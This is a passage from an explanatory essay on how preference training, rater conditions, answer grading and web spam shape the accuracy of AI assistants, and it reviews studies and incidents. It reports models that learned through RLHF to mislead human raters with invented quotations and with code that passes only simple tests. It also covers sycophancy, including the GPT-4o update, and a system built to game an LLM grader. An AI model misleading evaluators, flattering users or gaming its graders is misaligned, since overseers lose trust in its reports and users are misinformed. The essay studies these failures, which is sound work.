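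Quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68). This may be partly because better replies deserve more confidence, but Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that preference training also makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality scores.

### Training that makes errors harder to spot

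Preference training may also make raters worse at judging a model's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing models before and after such training. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check both whether the model was right and whether people thought it was.

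The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned extra pay for correct verdicts. Participants did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

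| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen three successful training runs.

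The trained reading model argued better for wrong answers. In one case it supported its choice with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to spot. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them but still made more mistakes, so laziness doesn't explain the results.

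The programming task shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. In a pilot study, people checked a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write programs that often passed the tests people thought of but failed on harder cases. The programs were also more tangled, so people found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests.

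The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long for most people to read in the three minutes allowed, and the models were small by today's standards, at about 7 billion parameters. The exact percentages may not apply to current assistants. But real raters also work under time pressure. Hurried training data can't fully explain the results, because the people whose evaluations trained the first reward model had no time limit.

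Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the paper's most useful result for developers because it suggests that the harm came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Agreeing with the user

Some errors appeal to raters because the user already believes them. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it goes along with a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this behavior in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell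 by up to 27%.

The problem has persisted in newer models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models from seven families agreed with wrong beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time after a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X". Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

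To find out whether raters were partly responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

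The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user's misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually won, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply still won 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts.

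Shapira and colleagues' mathematics helps explain why good explanations matter so much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, weak training pushes an assistant towards agreement if agreeing replies have better average log-odds against correcting ones. Suppose agreement beats nine out of ten possible corrections 60% of the time but loses to the tenth, an excellent explanation, 99% of the time. The average is

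0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09

This is negative, so training favors correction even though most corrections usually lose. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy by including corrections that people find very persuasive in their data.

Shapira and colleagues then measured publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. On about 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When they selected the highest-scoring of several replies to those questions, sycophancy rose with the number of replies. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced it. Stronger training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.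 This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that optimizing for Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

The strongest reason not to put all the blame on raters is that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, a point made by researchers at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). They compared preferred and rejected replies in three sets of human preference data. In Anthropic's set, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

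Some worrying cases don't show up in the averages. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore influence the problem a good deal by choosing whom they ask and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these data, so they couldn't show how much sycophancy a small gap produces, but the worked example showed that training can turn a small preference into a large change in behavior. Human raters are probably one of several causes, since Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in a model before its reinforcement learning began.

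Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't automatically solve the problem, because the wording of a standard matters for AI judges just as it does for Google's raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training a small model with 20 such sets of instructions, they found inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. They had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

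Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the assistant as little as possible. They haven't tested the penalty in a full training run, and it would be difficult to use in practice because the developer must know which beliefs are false.

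### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

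Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If user feedback has 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.57 to 0.52. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. Even with both signals unchanged, the order flips once user feedback has more than 40% of the weight.

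Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are riskier than contractors' ratings in one respect, because the user rating the answer also asked the question and may hold the misconception behind it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on user feedback produces more sycophancy than training on feedback from independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. Its standard tests looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the test and trial results, and later called this "the wrong call". As with the Bing bug, a fault had improved the measures of use.

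By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people eventually find annoying, but not with errors they never discover. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

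In its second statement, OpenAI promised more useful changes. It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early. It would also treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress, so the new policy was a real improvement in how it treated accuracy, at least on paper.

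The explanation comes from OpenAI alone, and the company called it an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### The people who rate Gemini

Google pays contractors to rate answers from Gemini, as it did for Gemini's predecessor, Bard. In 2023, some Bard raters earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing answers very quickly, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

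In December 2024, raters who worked on Gemini through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic were no longer allowed to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, such as those on coding or mathematics. Google told GlobalLogic to make the change, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a report by TechCrunch. Android Authority quotes the new instruction to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

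There is a case for this rule, because someone with no medical training can judge whether an answer about a drug is clear and polite and looks complete, and Google may want ratings of those qualities on every subject. But the rule is dangerous if the ratings feed into a single score for quality. In terms of the worked example, the old rule removed many of the comparisons in which p was close to zero, and the new one put them back. Those comparisons also involve the questions on which a confident tone is most likely to pass for knowledge.

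The blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces Varsha Bansal's September 2025 Guardian investigation into thousands of "overworked, underpaid" people who rate Google's AI. GlobalLogic's raters in the US earned between $16 and $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. One GlobalLogic worker told the trade union CWA, "I am treated like a robot". Another, a rater, felt pressure to work faster while she was handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and she imagined someone who had just received the diagnosis reading the text she was editing.

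About a week later, Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relayed a report that hundreds of these workers had lost their jobs. The accounts come from workers in a dispute with their employers and don't include error rates. But time pressure very plausibly lowers p, since checking a claim about chemotherapy takes much longer than noticing that the answer reads well. Raters' condition may matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit to detect when changes in raters' state bias their choices, because a reward model can learn that bias too.

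Google told the Guardian that raters give outside feedback that helps it measure how well its systems work, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The company had long given a similar answer about its search raters, and court testimony later showed that it trained several ranking models on their scores. That history is a reason to read "directly" carefully, although it doesn't prove that Google trains Gemini on these ratings. Even if Google uses them only to measure quality, raters who miss errors could lead it to mistake a less accurate model for a better one and release it. Google could answer the criticism more convincingly by planting known errors in the answers it sends to raters and publishing the share they catch.

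## Grading assistants for correctness and for admitting doubt, 2023–2026

Google ranked pages largely by authority because it couldn't check the truth of billions of them. An AI developer needs to check only the answers to the questions it uses for training and testing, which numbered in the tens of thousands for InstructGPT. If correct answers earn the highest rewards in training, the assistant may also become more accurate on questions that nobody checks.

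When a question has one short right answer, software can grade an assistant's reply by comparing it with an answer key, but it can still make mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, software that looked for exact matches missed about half of the correct answers. A closer review moved Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking from fifth place to third. Most questions people ask an assistant need a longer reply, which can contain both correct and incorrect statements.

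### Checking an answer claim by claim

For longer replies, developers can have software check each claim separately, as Xu and colleagues did with AI Overviews. Two systems that *EAVer* (2026) describes, FacTool (2023) and SAFE (2024), write their own search queries to find evidence, so they don't have to rely on the pages an answer cites.

Suppose an assistant says that adults can take eight 500mg paracetamol tablets in 24 hours, should leave four hours between doses, and can add any cold remedy they like. A good checker would find support for only the first two claims, so the answer would score 2/3.

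That score makes a poor training reward by itself, because an assistant can get a perfect 1 by stating a single safe fact. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that also pays for detail and relevance:

reward = s/n + λ ln(1 + s) + μ × relevance

Here n is the number of claims, s is the number with support, and λ and μ are weights. With λ = 0.1 and equal relevance, an answer whose only claim is supported gets 1.07 plus the relevance term, while an answer with nine of ten claims supported gets 1.13 plus the same term. Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta, who devised this reward, reported in 2025 that it lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests. Answers became 23% more detailed and no less helpful. But the formula treats all claims alike, so an unsupported claim lowers the reward by the same amount whether it misstates a brand name or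 doubles a dose.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead subtracts a fixed penalty ε for every claim, so a correct claim earns 1 − ε and a wrong one loses ε. A claim with probability p of being right adds p − ε on average, so including it raises the assistant's expected reward only if p is greater than ε. Without the penalty, the assistant could raise its reward by adding doubtful claims.

Checking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer has left out. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) makes this point and adds, for each question, a list of the information a full answer should contain. For a question about paracetamol, the list might include the lower maximum dose for people under 50kg.

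Checkers also make mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs of medical answers, each consisting of an original and a copy with one clinically relevant error added. The checker identified the false statement as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right. If many were wrong, training on them would teach an assistant to leave out true statements that are hard to find online. A checker that searches the web can also be misled by a data void, and might have rated advice to eat rocks as supported.

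### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Developers also have to decide how much credit to give "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares assistants to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such an exam, a guess with a 1% chance of being right averages 0.01 points, which is still more than a blank gets. Of the ten popular AI tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with a made-up fact.

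Pretraining leaves gaps that a model can fill only by guessing. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

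Accuracy scores can hide the benefit of abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, compared two OpenAI models on the factual questions in SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

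The remedy they propose is an old one from human exams. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold written into the question. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Take an assistant that is 60% sure. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the assistant should abstain. The price per claim in *Think Through Uncertainty* applies the same rule inside a long answer, with ε in place of t.

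The Nature paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers the question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* imply these approximate results on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions:

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
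|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a team that wanted the best headline score would have rejected it. But with a penalty of just 1 point per error, the check improved every model's score.

Telling the models about the penalty also helped, since they abstained more as it rose, but they still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

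Newer models can also have high accuracy and still often give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57% accuracy on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, according to Live in the Future, but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave about 57 right answers and 38 wrong ones, and left about five unanswered. With one point for each right answer, it would score about +19 if each wrong answer lost one point and about −57 if each lost three.

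Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. If the reward is too high, the model can earn more by declining to answer questions it would probably have got right.

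### Matching the penalty to the stakes

Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect the harm it would do, but called this impractical because harm depends on the question, the product and the user. They accepted somewhat arbitrary thresholds, provided the question includes them.

Google had a similar problem with web pages and solved it roughly with its YMYL categories. Kalai and colleagues don't suggest it, but developers could use the same sorting by potential harm to set t. The thresholds below are only illustrations:

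| Topic | t | Cost of an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing jeans | 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Replacing a toothbrush | 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| A drug dose | 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

An assistant that is 80% sure would answer the questions about jeans and toothbrushes, but it would look up the dose or admit its doubt. Three rough bands are much easier to agree on than an exact harm for every question, and Google's experience suggests that ordinary people can apply the bands fairly consistently.

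One objection is that the assistant would refuse too often. The scoring gives silence zero points, as if it did no harm, but someone with chest pain who gets no advice may stay at home. Let L be the cost of an error and A the cost of saying nothing. Answering is then better when

p > (L − A)/(L + 1)

With L = 9 and A = 0, the threshold is 0.9. If the assistant loses 4 points for silence, the threshold drops to 0.5. The right threshold for emergencies may therefore be quite low, even though the stakes are high. An assistant can also give a partial answer, such as telling the person to call an ambulance while admitting that it can't identify the cause. Developers should score such replies separately from complete refusals, and should test for refusals on questions the assistant can easily answer.

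The assistant may also misjudge the stakes, since paracetamol seems harmless to many people. If it is 80% confident and treats a dose question like one about jeans, it will answer and score −1.0 on average, when not answering would have scored zero. If it treats a jeans question like one about a dose, it loses only the 0.6 points that an answer would have earned on average. In this example, topics whose stakes are unclear belong in the stricter band.

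Overconfidence is a harder problem. If a model is right only 80% of the time when it is 95% sure, it will answer the dose question and lose a point on average. The negative scores in the Nature paper show that overconfidence was common in leading models. Besides changing the scoring, developers therefore need to train and test calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

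### Marks from physicians

Many medical questions have no single right answer, so HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses expert rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, its judgments matched doctors' about as often as doctors' judgments matched each other's.

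Scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to a chart by OpenAI. On the hardest conversations, the same models scored 0.0%, 31.6% and 46.2%.

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. OpenAI said GPT-5.4 beat doctors on it even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *MDIA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians had the best published score, 0.590. It warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also supplies the test, and says such results can't replace trials with clinicians.

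These scores are good evidence that OpenAI's assistants have learned to include what physicians want to see, but much weaker evidence that the answers contain no dangerous errors. Farrow and colleagues tested this with their pairs of answers, using 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction and an invented study. Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, looked at a sample, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

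The most common result was that the good answer and the damaged one got the same score. On HealthBench, the rubrics scored 0.599 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the good answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional, with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, did little better than chance. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although clinicians agreed unanimously that they could change a patient's care. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made almost no difference to the score.

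A rubric written before the answer exists can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false statement an assistant might add. If the paracetamol rubric requires only that the answer mention a daily limit, an answer that wrongly gives the limit as forty grams may pass.

Criteria that check particular facts do help. When Farrow and colleagues removed them in a separate experiment, the separation score on the hardest errors fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. They tried claim checking only on 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored as ties, so the two methods catch different errors. A sensible test would use a rubric to find omissions and a claim checker to find false additions, with clinicians reviewing the claims the checker flags.

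How a rubric adds up points also matters. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted the criteria by hand without a transparent rationale. HealthBench also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so an answer that loses points for a serious mistake can still score well overall. ClinConsensus, a Chinese test with 2,500 cases, instead requires an answer to meet enough of the criteria together.

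Experts have written similar rubrics for questions about scams, hacked accounts and privacy. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 such questions based on Reddit posts. The average score was 82%, but one answer in ten scored below 65%, and some of these gave harmful advice. Newer versions of a model were usually about as good as older ones, and sometimes slightly worse.

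HelpBench gives an answer points for each listed error it avoids, so its scores look higher than they would under HealthBench's rules. One sample question, about hiding the use of the anonymity network Tor, has 13 points for correct statements and 8 for avoiding false ones. A blank reply would earn 8 of the 21 factual points, or 38%.

### Models that mark other systems

GPT-4.1's role on HealthBench resembles one Microsoft had already given a language model in search. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that Bing had used language models, together with expert human labelers, for most of its offline quality measures since late 2022.

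Microsoft started with people who had rated the results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad. It then chose a language model and worded its instructions to match these ratings as closely as possible. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers and cost a twentieth as much, while Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers. When Bing retrained parts of its ranking on the model's labels, relevance improved in one step by about as much as it normally did in six months.

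Every week, trained assessors relabeled a sample of the model's judgments for Microsoft. When large disagreements appeared, the model was right about as often as the assessors. Bing also kept separate safeguards, with editorial input for health and finance. This was wise because the model learned to predict what searchers liked, and Thomas and colleagues admit that unreliable results can sway searchers.

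Search researchers raised a more basic objection. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) asked early on why a model that is good at judging which results are relevant shouldn't also rank them. Once a search engine uses its grader to choose results, the grader is largely evaluating its own choices. This is a more extreme form of the "teaching to the test" problem that Oard described at Google's trial.

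*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examined the 2024 TREC competition, which used UMBRELA, an open-source copy of Bing's labeling method. Overall, UMBRELA ranked the competing systems much as people did, with a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. But among the top 20 systems the correlation was only 0.51, which means the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) explains that a high correlation is easier to get when the systems vary widely in quality.

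A team from Clarke's university, Waterloo, had entered a system designed to exploit this kind of grading. It used GPT-4o to judge results and put the ones judged best first. The system ranked fifth when UMBRELA did the grading and 28th when people did.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a competition in which every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when UMBRELA judged the results, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. Among the top five, the systems UMBRELA ranked higher tended to rank lower under human judgment. People had judged results for only 27 queries, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap in scores is too large to dismiss.

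In the same simulation, reordering results with UMBRELA consistently made the systems better in people's judgment as well. A model grader can therefore be useful for training, as it was at Bing, but the developer then needs a different measure of how much the system has improved.

Soboroff (2024) objects in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a model grader also puts a ceiling on measured performance, because a system better than the grader will lose marks wherever they disagree. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* points out that human graders set a ceiling too. For factual statements, checking the disputed ones against evidence avoids both ceilings.

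As late as January 2026, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* reported that many studies discussed the risk of circular grading but few had tested it. If a company trains a medical assistant to score well with GPT-4.1 as the grader and then reports GPT-4.1's scores, part of the reported gain may not be real. Changing the grader wouldn't solve every problem, though. When Farrow and colleagues tried graders from Google and the Chinese company Z.ai on HealthBench's rubrics, ties were still the most common result.

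### Do better scores help users?

The most worrying evidence comes from a randomized trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, first published in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they liked.

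Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow a correct suggestion from the assistant.

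These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also weren't really ill. But the gap is so large that developers shouldn't assume a model that scores well on written cases will help patients. The study's tests with simulated patients also didn't predict the problems real people had. Developers need to test whether people make better decisions with the assistant than without it.

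Voting questions are a simpler test than medical ones, because election offices publish the right answers and users have fewer relevant details to leave out. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

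Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. The test didn't measure whether anyone missed a deadline. With t = 0.9, and assuming the other 86% of answers were all correct, the chatbots' combined score would be 86 − 14 × 9 = −40 points per 100 questions, lower than if they had sent every voter to the election office's website.

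Neither case shows that training for accuracy is useless. In the Oxford trial, the assistant had much of the knowledge but it didn't reach the user, which calls for better questions from the assistant. The voting answers were wrong to begin with, which calls for a fresh search of official pages. A developer can't tell from a single accuracy score which of these problems to fix.

### How far accuracy training spreads

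A developer can't train an assistant on every drug, deadline and tax rule, so training for accuracy is much more useful if it generalizes to new subjects. That may depend on whether the model learns a principle or only a set of cases.

Anthropic's experiments are the most relevant, although they concern ethical behavior rather than factual accuracy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

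Training on principles can generalize further than training on examples, which is a good reason to teach reasons as well as examples. But it can still generalize too little to rely on. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in an update on the interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

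How often models admit ignorance varies widely between tasks. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented species and allowed them to answer "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the invented species as unknown, and Grok 4 did so for 96.0%. *CulturalRiddles* also instructed models to admit when they didn't know, but they did so in only 0.80% of 132,940 responses, and no model exceeded 3.81%. In the same test, 24.19% of responses were made up or unrelated to the riddle.

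The two tests used different models, and a riddle encourages guessing more than a question about a bacterium does. Still, a developer who saw only the results for the invented species might have concluded that the best models had learned to say "I don't know". To test directly whether admitting doubt carries over from one subject to others, developers could reward a model for well-placed doubt about medicines, then measure its errors and refusals on voting rules, pensions and riddles. They could run the test twice, once with examples alone and once with an added explanation of why a wrong dose is worse than no answer.

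## Spam against search and against AI answers, 2022–2026

Even a well-trained assistant can give a false answer if it relies on a false page. Some people publish false pages to sell something or spread a lie. Search companies have fought such pages since the 1990s, and language models have made this harder by making text almost free to produce.

The content farms that Panda targeted paid about 50 cents per article, so a site with 1,000 articles cost $500. If a language model writes 1,000 articles of 1,500 tokens each, at an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens, the text costs $1.50, and a domain name adds perhaps $10. If each site earns $5 a day until a ranking update removes it after 60 days, each takes in $300. The content farm loses $200, while the AI spammer makes nearly $290 and can immediately build another site.

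### A year of product reviews

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) investigated the common complaint that spam was ruining search results. They chose 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones", and saved the top 20 results from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They did this first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

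The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when a reader buys the product. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple search engine built for research that ranks 200 million popular pages by the words they contain.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Google | 29% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
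| ChatNoir's whole collection | 2.35% |

Affiliate links aren't spam in themselves, and a search for the best headphones should turn up more of them than a random sample of the web. ChatNoir's 18% is therefore a fairer comparison than the 2.35%, though still an imperfect one, because ChatNoir covers fewer pages and spammers don't write for it. But on Google and Bing, higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. When the researchers classified the websites that appeared most often by hand, they judged 9% of Google's and 23% of Bing's to be outright spam.

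Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of an update, but between updates, pages with many affiliate links slowly regained their places. Bevendorff and colleagues called the updates' effect "noticeable, yet mostly short-lived". Over the whole period, Google's results improved somewhat, and Bing greatly reduced the number of links on the worst affiliate pages in its results. The text of the pages returned by all three engines became more repetitive.

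Google replied that the study looked "narrowly at product review content", Fast Company reported. That objection is fair, because reviews attract spam by earning commissions, and answers to most health questions don't earn any. The researchers also didn't check whether the reviews were accurate. Repetitive wording is only weak evidence of poor quality, because a correct table of drug doses is repetitive too.

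### Google's rules of March 2024

On March 5, 2024, Google announced three new spam rules in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The first, on "scaled content abuse", prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created". Google's earlier rule was about automatically generated content, but by 2024 it wasn't always clear whether a person or a program had written a bad page. Under the new wording, Google doesn't have to determine this before applying the rule.

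The second rule covers expired domains. Spammers buy the web address of a closed site and use its old reputation to promote worthless pages. One of Google's examples is a medical charity's former site that now sells medical products. Bevendorff and colleagues had found several spam sites that had probably been bought in this way or hijacked.

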